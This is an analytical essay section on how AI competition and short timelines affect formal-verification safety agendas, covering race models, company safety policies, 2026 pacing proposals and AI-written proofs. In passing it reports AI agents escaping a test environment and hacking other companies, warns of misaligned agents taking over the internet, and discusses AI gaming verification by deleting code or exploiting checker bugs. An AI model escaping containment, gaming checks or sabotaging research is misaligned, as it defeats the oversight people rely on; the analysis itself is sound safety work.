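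Proofs would not be enough under less favourable assumptions. If the restrictions lasted 30 years and people got only 3% of AI's value in the meantime, 23% of the total would remain, and both players would prefer a race. If the players put the chance of disaster at 10% instead of 50%, racing against a restrained rival would be worth 0.90, so each would be tempted to break the agreement. Dalrymple's appendix also shows that cooperation becomes less stable when the estimated risk of an accident is lower. The original plan therefore needed governments and developers to agree on the danger as well as the solution.

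ARIA had set aside £18 million for one non-profit organisation to train specialised AI that could help write world models, find proofs and produce easily verified controllers. It cancelled this part of the programme in November 2025, after paying several teams to develop full proposals. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than expected. Dalrymple thought general-purpose AI would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities "by default", so there was much less reason to pay a special team to develop them.

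Dalrymple also said that shorter timelines meant the programme had to make an impact sooner. This favoured software, because researchers can quickly find out whether it works. The leading idea was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose equipment now often communicates over the internet instead of through dedicated wires.

By May 2026 Ammann was directing the programme and had written a new plan for it, *Safeguarded AI*. *Safeguarded AI* moved the £18 million to open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents could use to write and check mathematical models and proofs. Ammann wrote that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had "become less likely", so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. ARIA was still inviting proposals on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page in December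 2026. Teams would work in eight-week cycles to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team would then attack the software.

Fast progress made the programme's tools cheaper to build, because ARIA no longer had to pay for specialised AI. Outside AI safety, Kleppmann (2025) similarly forecast in *Prediction* that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. But fast progress also meant that the programme lost its original route to reducing the risk from powerful AI, which depended on a global agreement. Ammann did not blame competition or weak governance for this, but both make such an agreement harder to reach, and faster progress leaves less time to negotiate one.

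The rush helped the programme's technical work but hurt the adoption of that work, so the programme doesn't fit the simple example in which a rush makes every agenda more likely to fail. ARIA kept the research and gave up on the part that needed an international agreement. MIRI had reacted to similar pressure in the opposite way, by giving up on research that seemed too slow and turning to policy.

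The remaining work is useful, but it addresses a different part of the danger. A commenter on Ammann's 2025 essay thought better software security would be great but was "not really an AI safety agenda". Another replied that AI companies are far from secure enough to stop a determined state from stealing their models, and that a stolen model could ruin any plan to use AI safely. Preventing theft was also one of the two minimum goals in Hobbhahn's plan for a short deadline, so verified software could support the quick methods as well as protect infrastructure. It would do much less about a company that trained a misaligned model on its own secure computers and then gave it real power. The original gatekeepers were meant to handle that case, but they can do so only if companies agree to use them.

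## Whether competition and the deadline are as binding as the argument assumes

Like gatekeepers, other safeguards need some cooperation between rivals, because even a quick empirical method takes weeks or months that a close rival could use to get ahead. The case for a shared cause of failure assumes that developers mostly can't slow down for one another and that dangerous AI is only a few years away, but either assumption could be wrong.

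### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition could reduce safety. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

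The payoffs depend on how much the teams hate losing to each other, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity and write as *e*:

- A team that builds a successful AI gets 1.
- A team whose rival builds a successful AI gets 1 − *e*.
- After a disaster, every team gets 0.

With *e* at 0, a team doesn't care who wins. With *e* at 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have μ and *e* both at 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time without risk of disaster, for an expected payoff of 0.5. But a team that cut its safety to 0.8 would win 68% of races against a fully cautious rival and avoid disaster in 80% of those wins, raising its expected payoff to 0.544. The rival has the same incentive, so they undercut each other until both reach a safety level of 0.5, the Nash equilibrium, where neither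 can gain by changing alone. Half of all races then end in disaster and each team's expected payoff is only 0.25, so both would be better off if somebody could hold them to complete safety.

For *n* teams that know nothing about capabilities, the equilibrium safety level is μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take bigger risks. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows, with a safety level equal to its lead in capability divided by *e*. With *e* at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead builds a safe AI only 30% of the time. This lead in capability is the closest thing in the model to lead time.

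The table applies their formulas with μ = 1 and gives the chance of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous here. There is an exception for the number of teams at higher values of μ when teams know only their own capabilities, because a large field will probably include a strong team that can be careful and still win. Information also raises the risk, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks than a team that knows nothing.

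A high μ means that skill matters a lot in building AI and that skimping on safety gains a team little. With two hostile teams that know nothing, raising μ from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to zero. Alignment researchers have some influence over this, because rivals gain little by skipping a method with a small safety tax. Since the tax is much larger for some agendas than for others, the choice of agenda may affect how dangerous the race is. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggest directing research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage.

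The race in this model has only one round, so the teams can't watch each other and respond. They also can't make an agreement, though Armstrong and colleagues think friendlier teams might. In the even more pessimistic model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a player deciding whether to deploy first compares winning with losing to a rival. If a catastrophe would hurt the player equally in both cases, its size cancels out of the comparison, and the players race however large it is.

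A newer model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) qualifies this. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises it, two firms choose how fast to advance, and both face the same risk of disaster. If the risk is low they may race forever, but a high risk rules out racing. The result probably differs from that of a pure contest to deploy first because a firm that slows down in this model makes disaster less likely, instead of just letting its rival win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also considers how self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

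Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. This is compatible with the older result on information, though the two seem opposed. A team that knows its rival is close may become more reckless if they have no agreement, but under an agreement each side needs to see that the other is keeping its word. Proofs that rivals can check could show this. The theory doesn't settle how binding competition is, because that depends largely on how dangerous developers believe AI to be and how much they can find out about each other.

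### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about their rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tracks and prepares for AI abilities that could cause severe harm. In announcing it, OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that this clause had drawn criticism. OpenAI's defence is the set of conditions it attached. It promised to confirm first that the risks really had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

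Anthropic's safety policy now gives more weight to what its rivals do. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wants every developer to follow the recommendations, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

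Anthropic accepts some firmer duties that depend on its competitors, mainly for "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that probably account for much of a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development as long as this takes, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
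- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, Anthropic must match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does.

Anthropic makes a weaker promise about safety measures that a rival has introduced and Anthropic could copy at similar cost. It will make a significant effort to match them, but won't necessarily delay.

None of this requires a delay in a close race where some competitors have weak safeguards, which is where the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in such cases. The first duty may not apply now either. Anthropic has said that it meets its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American frontier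 companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). With rivals that close, it would be hard to find clear evidence that none will soon have a similar model.

The two policies therefore have opposite defaults. OpenAI keeps its requirements unless a rival releases something dangerous, in which case it may loosen them. Anthropic doesn't generally bind itself to the industry-wide standard, but it accepts that standard if it is well ahead of its rivals, and it commits to matching them if they are all careful.

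Anthropic defends its change of policy as a response to a collective action problem. If careful developers paused and others didn't, it argues, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. But Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

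Anthropic's argument is reasonable for any one company, but every company can make it, which is how the two teams in the model end up at a safety level of 0.5. According to the policy, the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic loosened its commitments in anticipation of careless rivals. But Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report if the risks posed by other developers play a major part in a decision to go ahead, which is at least a check on this reasoning.

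What companies do is stronger evidence than what they write about their rivals, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down somewhat. In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the breach forced OpenAI to pause training its own models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic had no such incident, but it later delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and was moving another 100-plus technical staff to safety and security work.

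Competition clearly limits what these companies will promise, but it leaves them some room to act. If the nearest rival is three months behind, the six-week delay is half the lead, and a company that always did what the race model's harsher cases predict wouldn't have chosen it.

### Two reasons to doubt the race

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the deadline, arguing that AI will change the world over decades, much as electricity did. After a method is invented, companies must turn it into products, people must learn to use them, and organisations must rearrange their work around them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and production lines. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

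They also doubt that competition always reduces safety. Uber sold its self-driving unit after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis after Cruise lost its California permits following an accident. Waymo, which was more cautious, expanded. If AI follows this pattern, regulators and customers will punish careless companies, and researchers will have far longer than a few years to finish even slow projects.

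The AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), argued that AI was already spreading much faster than earlier technologies, since professionals could start using a chatbot without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. It also argued that AI able to do AI research could overcome the limits they saw on the pace of invention.

By late 2026 the reply looks stronger on the point that matters most for alignment agendas. Hospitals and factories may well take decades to adopt AI fully, but a company that automates AI research can use it without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. Anthropic, for example, already uses Claude to help build Claude's successor. The July incident also showed that AI agents can do harm in places that never chose to adopt them. Slow adoption would still limit some dangers, such as a mistake by an AI that runs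 a hospital, but it gives less protection against a model that becomes dangerous inside the company developing it.

The comparison with cars fits some AI failures better than others. The reputational and financial damage from a crash falls mostly on the company responsible, which gives it a selfish reason to be careful. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race on this basis, in which teams that ignore safety move faster but bear the risk of a setback or disaster themselves. An AI takeover, however, would harm every company, including the careful ones. Many smaller failures are more like car crashes, and for those the market may work as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

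Amodei (2026) believes that competition can improve safety. When new employees join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, though he has a stake in believing it, and it probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice. He also accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

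Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, makes a different objection in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He finds little evidence that China's government was racing to build superintelligence rather than to use AI across its economy. American companies and officials nonetheless talked of a race, often to argue against regulation. He worries that such talk could start a real race by making each side expect the worst of the other.

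The competition between American companies is real, since their models are only months apart. But those companies are all subject to one government, which could in principle slow them all down with a single law. The supposed race with China matters because it is a standard argument against passing such a law. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

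The race with China is also the part of the argument most open to Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind, which is evidence of China's technical ability but not of its government's intentions. Amodei's essay also welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so the two governments can cooperate to some degree. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes the danger of a race seriously, but the consequences it describes support part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's case. A race would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research, and officials who feared falling behind might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. If talk of a race makes officials more willing to accept that risk, it does harm even if the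 rivalry was exaggerated at first.

### Attempts to slow down in 2026

Some of the people best placed to judge the pressure have asked for help in resisting it. In a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. Willison (2026) reported that there were 1,324 signatories by early August, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. As Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, they wanted a way to slow down if necessary but didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

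This is roughly what the race model predicts, since employees who think they are in such a race have good reason to ask for an outside party to enforce rules.

The first official response was milder. In late September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The government later gave developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Auditors could help rivals trust each other, but the accord let the companies set the pace of development.

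Amodei (2026) had already called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September. He argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks researchers could now learn a great deal from extra time. He wanted outside evaluators placed in every company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments.

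In November Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed that any company that has trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities should have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. For now Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days on its own, about a fifth as long, as an experiment that may be extended. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) pointed to the gap as a sign of the pressure on Anthropic from its investors and rivals. The gap is probably also the clearest measure of that pressure so far.

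David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). In regulatory capture, an industry shapes the rules meant to control it, often so that established companies gain at the expense of newcomers. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had raised a related concern about Amodei's September essay. Karpf agreed that an unrestrained race was likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and asked whether the industry should regulate itself.

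There are grounds for this suspicion. In October *Politico* published an AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the main one then before Congress, and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. But the waiting period is a poor example of regulatory capture, because it would mostly restrain whichever company had just moved ahead and give the others time to catch up. Amodei's November essay also said that federal law should set a minimum standard and that states should be free to go further in most areas. The suspicion is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the law, but it doesn't show that a mandatory wait would be a bad policy.

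Members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate AI by early December, though none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. Both rely on independent organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use. It is the only one of the three that deals directly with pace, because the government could require companies to limit how fast capabilities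 grow. The government could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft has one Republican backer, so its prospects are uncertain.

The government could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately under the draft, but most of the other measures would begin only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. If AI continues to advance at twice its earlier pace, developers would make about as much progress in those 18 months as they used to make in three years. In his September essay, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet. On that estimate, the draft's limits on growth would arrive too late for the first serious danger, though they might still help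 with later ones.

### What two or three months would buy

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants companies to stop whether or not their rivals do, thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumes that the point of no return comes six model generations after full recursive self-improvement begins. Waiting 14 days at each generation would then add only 84 days.

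By the same calculation, six of the longer waits, at 60 to 90 days each, would add about 12 to 18 months. Amodei thinks that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment.

Both totals assume that progress stops during each wait, which Häggström recognises is generous. A company could continue its research with the previous model. If it worked at half speed during the waits, the longer waits would add only six to nine months, and Anthropic's would add six weeks. Six to nine months is about as much time as American companies could lose and still stay ahead, if China's developers are still half a year behind and don't slow down.

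Delays on this scale could make a large difference to an empirical agenda. The team in the earlier example needs six months to repair each new generation of models, so it falls 12 months further behind each year if a new generation arrives every three months. Adding a full 14 days between generations would reduce that to about nine months, and adding 60 days would reduce it to a little over two. With 90 extra days, the team could keep up. The difference between what Anthropic has adopted and what Amodei recommends could therefore determine whether testing and repair keep pace with new models.

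Anthropic's six-week delay suggests what developers might do with the time. Amodei said it helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is a lot of work for a short delay, but the number of fixes doesn't show how much safer the company became, and better security doesn't necessarily improve alignment. Unless regulators set conditions, a company could instead spend a mandatory 90-day wait preparing its next training run.

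Formal agendas would gain less evenly from a slowdown. In an earlier example, dangerous AI arrived after 3, 6, 10 or 20 years with equal probability, and a formal team needed 12 years to remove 90% of the danger. If a slowdown pushed every date back by one year, the team would still finish in time in only one case out of four, and its average contribution would stay at 22.5%. A two-year delay would move the third date to year 12, giving the team just enough time in a second case and doubling its average contribution to 45%. The empirical team in the same example would gain 2.5 percentage points from one extra year and 5 from two.

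A delay of a few months will therefore do nothing for most slow projects, but it will greatly help one that is nearly finished. The tamper-proof chips that Petrie and Aarne proposed could be such a project, because on their most optimistic schedule a short delay might be enough for the chips to arrive in time. Even a 60-day delay would leave time for smaller formal products, since ARIA's teams could complete one full eight-week cycle of work on verified security software before a developer started using its new model to develop the next one.

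A verified general-purpose assistant would need much more time than that. For work on that scale, the important part of Amodei's proposal is the agency's power to lengthen the wait. If the agency thought the safety case was too weak, it could extend a pause of a few months to several years. That power would also make the proposal much harder to pass, since developers and their investors would have to accept a delay with no fixed end.

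## Whether AI labour removes the time disadvantage of formal methods

Delaying dangerous AI would give slow research more time, and handing much of the research to AI could speed it up. If AI agents could do a decade of work on formal methods in a year or two, a short deadline would be a much weaker reason to expect provable safety to fail.

### Unfinished theory as a starting point

Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that theorists should keep working even if they have no hope of finishing in time. Once AI can do alignment research, people can ask it to continue an incomplete theory. Without one, they would have to rely more completely on the AI's own judgement about what matters. The better they already understand the subject, the better they can direct the AI. Partial progress in the last few years, or even months, before AI takes over the research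 could therefore be valuable.

This argument holds even if AGI arrives early. In the earlier example, a formal team that needed 12 years achieved nothing if dangerous AI arrived in year 6. On Nesov's view, the first AIs to do research could still use the team's six years of work to see where to begin. Nesov mainly had agent foundations and decision theory in mind, because research on monitoring or inspecting today's models is more likely to be useful soon anyway.

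Commenters questioned several steps of this argument. One advised theorists to build credibility with the leaders of AI companies, because AI agents will develop a theory only if whoever controls their computing power wants it developed. Another thought those leaders would hardly matter as long as one company kept selling access to models nearly as good as its best, since anyone could use them for research. Others expected companies to keep most of their computing power for themselves once AI research became productive enough, or to sell the strongest models only to vetted customers. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to pause general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved lends this some support. Only about 6% of Anthropic's research computing went to safety in the week it sampled, so theorists would be competing for a small budget.

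Theory also takes time away from other work. One commenter guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful, because every hour spent on it is an hour lost to monitoring, interpretability or policy. Nesov's argument gives a good reason to think unfinished theory is worth something, but it doesn't show that it is worth more than the work it displaces. The same commenter worried that a flawed theory could entrench bad ideas, and that theorists have an obvious motive to believe their work will stay relevant.

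AI will speed up capabilities research too, and finishing alignment sooner doesn't help if dangerous AI also arrives sooner. One commenter thought safety research almost certainly couldn't outpace capabilities research, even from an equal start. Another rejected the idea of a contest decided by computing power and doubted that alignment research would be short of it.

Perhaps the most serious difficulty is that the AI doing the research may be misaligned. It could steer a theory in a harmful direction, or produce plausible rubbish that tired reviewers accept. Formal work has an advantage because people don't have to trust whoever wrote a proof. Kleppmann points out that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates while looking for a proof, since the proof checker will reject any invalid attempt and the model will have to try again. But the checker protects only the proof, which is one part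 of a guarantee.

### Four tasks behind a guarantee

Guaranteed safe AI involves four tasks: writing the specification, modelling the world, finding a proof and checking it. AI is well suited to finding proofs, because a computer can immediately check whether an attempt has worked. Specifications and world models can't be checked this way, so even if an AI produces a hundred specifications in an afternoon, someone still has to work out which is right.

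### What AI proved in 2026

The usual benchmark for how much work verification takes is seL4, the small operating-system core that formed part of DARPA's helicopter project. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-QED* that it took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. The proof covers about 8,700 lines of code and shows that they behave exactly as specified for every input. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) add in *The proof is in the spec* that experts spent years on the specification before any proof mattered.

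Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did this work with the company Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library random data to see whether it crashes. Software turned each test into a theorem stating that the test program never crashes, whatever data it receives. Claude then wrote a proof in the formal language Rocq, and Rocq's checker accepted or rejected it.

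When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the theorem for the patched version. It could have cheated by deleting code that might crash, so the scoring penalised patches and the system logged them for audit. Claude found hundreds of bugs, including some that only inputs of tens of megabytes could trigger.

These proofs are limited to 239 tests, inputs smaller than 64 MB, and a model of a single-threaded Linux program on a RISC-V processor, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). People had already written the tests and the models of the processor and operating system, and Claude wrote the proofs, which typically run to about 600,000 lines each. The whole project took a few weeks, compared with 20 person-years for seL4, though never crashing is a much weaker property than always behaving correctly. OpenNET's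 *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code conforms to a published technical standard, a result closer to seL4's.

A month earlier Anthropic had published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers, however large, satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) says that Claude worked "largely autonomously" for 11 days, writing 13 million lines in the proof language Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

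The agents had a known proof to follow, because Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem by 1995. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had been leading a human attempt at the same task, identifies their source as a 1995 exposition of the argument. They also adapted 106 files from earlier projects. Their first attempts failed because agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic reported that Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). In the successful run, agents used a system that let them write statements separately from proofs and look up each other's results. So people had a large part in organising the work, though they didn't guide it step by step.

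Axiom Math's staff were more closely involved when they formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages, written by around 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, names 31 contributors and includes the initial blueprint given to the agents. The project did more than translate the published proof, since it had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record and in one case took a different route to avoid a problem in the published argument.

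### Which tasks became faster

AI has made finding proofs much faster. The library project is probably a better guide to what AI could do for safety than Fermat's Last Theorem or the classification, because those two had human proofs to follow, and a proof about a new AI controller would not. Nobody had written out a proof that those 123 libraries wouldn't crash before Claude did.

Computers already checked proofs before AI, and although AI has made checking slightly more troublesome, it is still well worth doing. When Buzzard compiled the Fermat proof on a 96-core machine, it took nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. That is a nuisance but hardly an obstacle. A bug in the checker would be worse, because an AI searching for any accepted proof might exploit the bug instead of finding a real proof. Lean had such a bug in 2026. Xena's *…and the proof is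 checked in Lean* (2026) recommends some tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code. It also discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three of these papers, none of which had Lean code.

The library project avoided the specification problem by using tests that people had already written. Lim and colleagues at the National University of Singapore show what such tests can miss, using a made-up library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. The fuzz test opens a stream, reads once and stops, and a proof that it never crashes is valid. But the library compares each request with the total length of the stream instead of the amount left. A program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream therefore reads 16 bytes past the end, which could cause a crash or expose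 private data.

Lim and colleagues found that real fuzz tests also leave out most of a library's functions. In 29 of the libraries with published proofs, the tests used an average of 22.1% of the functions available to other programs. The researchers then had AI agents read each library's code and documentation, work out the rules for using it (such as opening a stream before reading it), and write a test program that could make any legal sequence of calls. These programs used 89.3% of the functions. People reviewed every program, but only had to inspect them lightly and didn't have to rewrite any.

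This is evidence that AI can speed up specification, at least where documentation already sets out the intended behaviour. Axiom Math provided more evidence in November with *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which describes how Axiom turned a 7,500-page reference on algebraic geometry into a library of definitions and theorems that other proofs can reuse. In both cases, though, people had already settled what the terms meant.

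Review is harder to speed up. Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, which secure a lot of internet traffic, because each has more than 2,000 functions and nobody could have reviewed the resulting specification properly. They also released their test programs as open challenges, since proofs about them would have to cover arbitrarily long sequences of calls. A better specification can also make the proof harder.

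Specifications need careful review because AI can get them wrong in ways that a proof checker can't detect. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI translator that was given the deliberately false claim that if 3*ˣ* = 5, then 3*ˣ*⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The translator's formal version made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3*ˣ* = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In another study they cite, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements compiled but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. People can't rely on a second AI to catch all of these errors, because AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in a study of software specifications.

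AI is helping to model computer processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof about a complete Linux program on x86 processors, which are far more common than RISC-V ones and harder to model. Experts guided AI models through the work. AI is less reliable at modelling a particular piece of software. According to Tolmach and Klaus, when leading models wrote formal descriptions of real systems, the descriptions had almost perfect syntax but matched the actual code only about 46% of the time. One description largely reproduced a textbook design from the appendix of a research paper and had little to do with the program it was meant to describe.

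All of these models are of computers, whose makers publish detailed specifications. None of the results makes it faster to model a power grid, let alone the people who use it.

### Does the help arrive too late?

Dickson anticipated much of this in 2024, accepting that AI would probably help with theorem proving but arguing that many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification. If overcoming those difficulties required superintelligence, its help would come "too late", because the danger would already have arrived.

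Ammann agreed in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that formal work needed to become much faster, and expected AI assistants to suggest parts of a model, propose corrections and generate surprising examples that expose gaps. Ammann considered full automation unwise, because mistakes or deliberate sabotage could enter the model unnoticed. Instead, narrow AI systems would help human experts, and the models would ideally remain short and clear enough for people to audit.

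Ammann has so far been closer to right than Dickson about proof. The evidence in early 2025 was modest: success on one benchmark of formal mathematics had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. By late 2026, AI still well short of superintelligence was completing proofs that would have taken experts many years. Dickson's claim about modelling and specification has held up better, though not completely. AI already drafts useful specifications for well-documented software, again without superintelligence, but people still have to judge the drafts. Human review is even more important now that general-purpose models do this work, rather than the narrow systems Ammann hoped to rely on.

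How much this helps depends on how a project divides its time. In the earlier example, with dangerous AI arriving in year 3, 6, 10 or 20, the 12-year formal team removed 22.5% of the danger on average. Suppose AI makes finding proofs 100 times faster and changes nothing else.

| Years spent on proof, out of 12 | Total time with AI | Danger removed on average | Danger removed if AI also arrives twice as fast |
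|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.1 years | 67.5% | 45% |
| 3 | 9.0 years | 45% | 22.5% |

The last column halves every arrival date to allow for AI speeding up capabilities too. A team that spends most of its time on proof is still much better off than it was at the start. A team that spends most of its time on specifications and models is no better or worse off, although it would have achieved nothing without AI help. The numbers are invented, but work on guaranteed safe AI is probably more like the second team's, because the hard part is modelling the world.

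This also suggests what formal researchers should do now. One commenter on Nesov's essay advised postponing engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering easy. Another thought that if AI help is near, researchers should prioritise finding a way to verify an approach and some evidence about whether it can work. Writing proofs by hand is now mostly a waste of scarce time. ARIA's new emphasis on tools for writing and checking models fits this advice, and so would careful work on what a specification should contain.

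### A verified library in an unverified system

Suppose an AI agent runs a power grid and receives sensor readings as compressed files, which engineers unpack with a library that has one of the October proofs. Attackers often use malformed files to crash a program or corrupt its memory. The proof means they cannot do this to the unpacking program, provided the file is under 64 MB, the program calls the library just as the test did, and the computer behaves as modelled.

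The proof doesn't apply if the grid's software calls the library in a different order, like the program that read twice, or runs it in several threads on another kind of processor. Even if the proof applies, the library could still unpack a reading of 49.2 hertz as 50.0 without crashing. Some fuzz tests rule out many such errors by compressing data, unpacking it and checking that the result matches the original, and a proof about one of those tests covers this property as well. The sensor's reading could also have been wrong before it was compressed.

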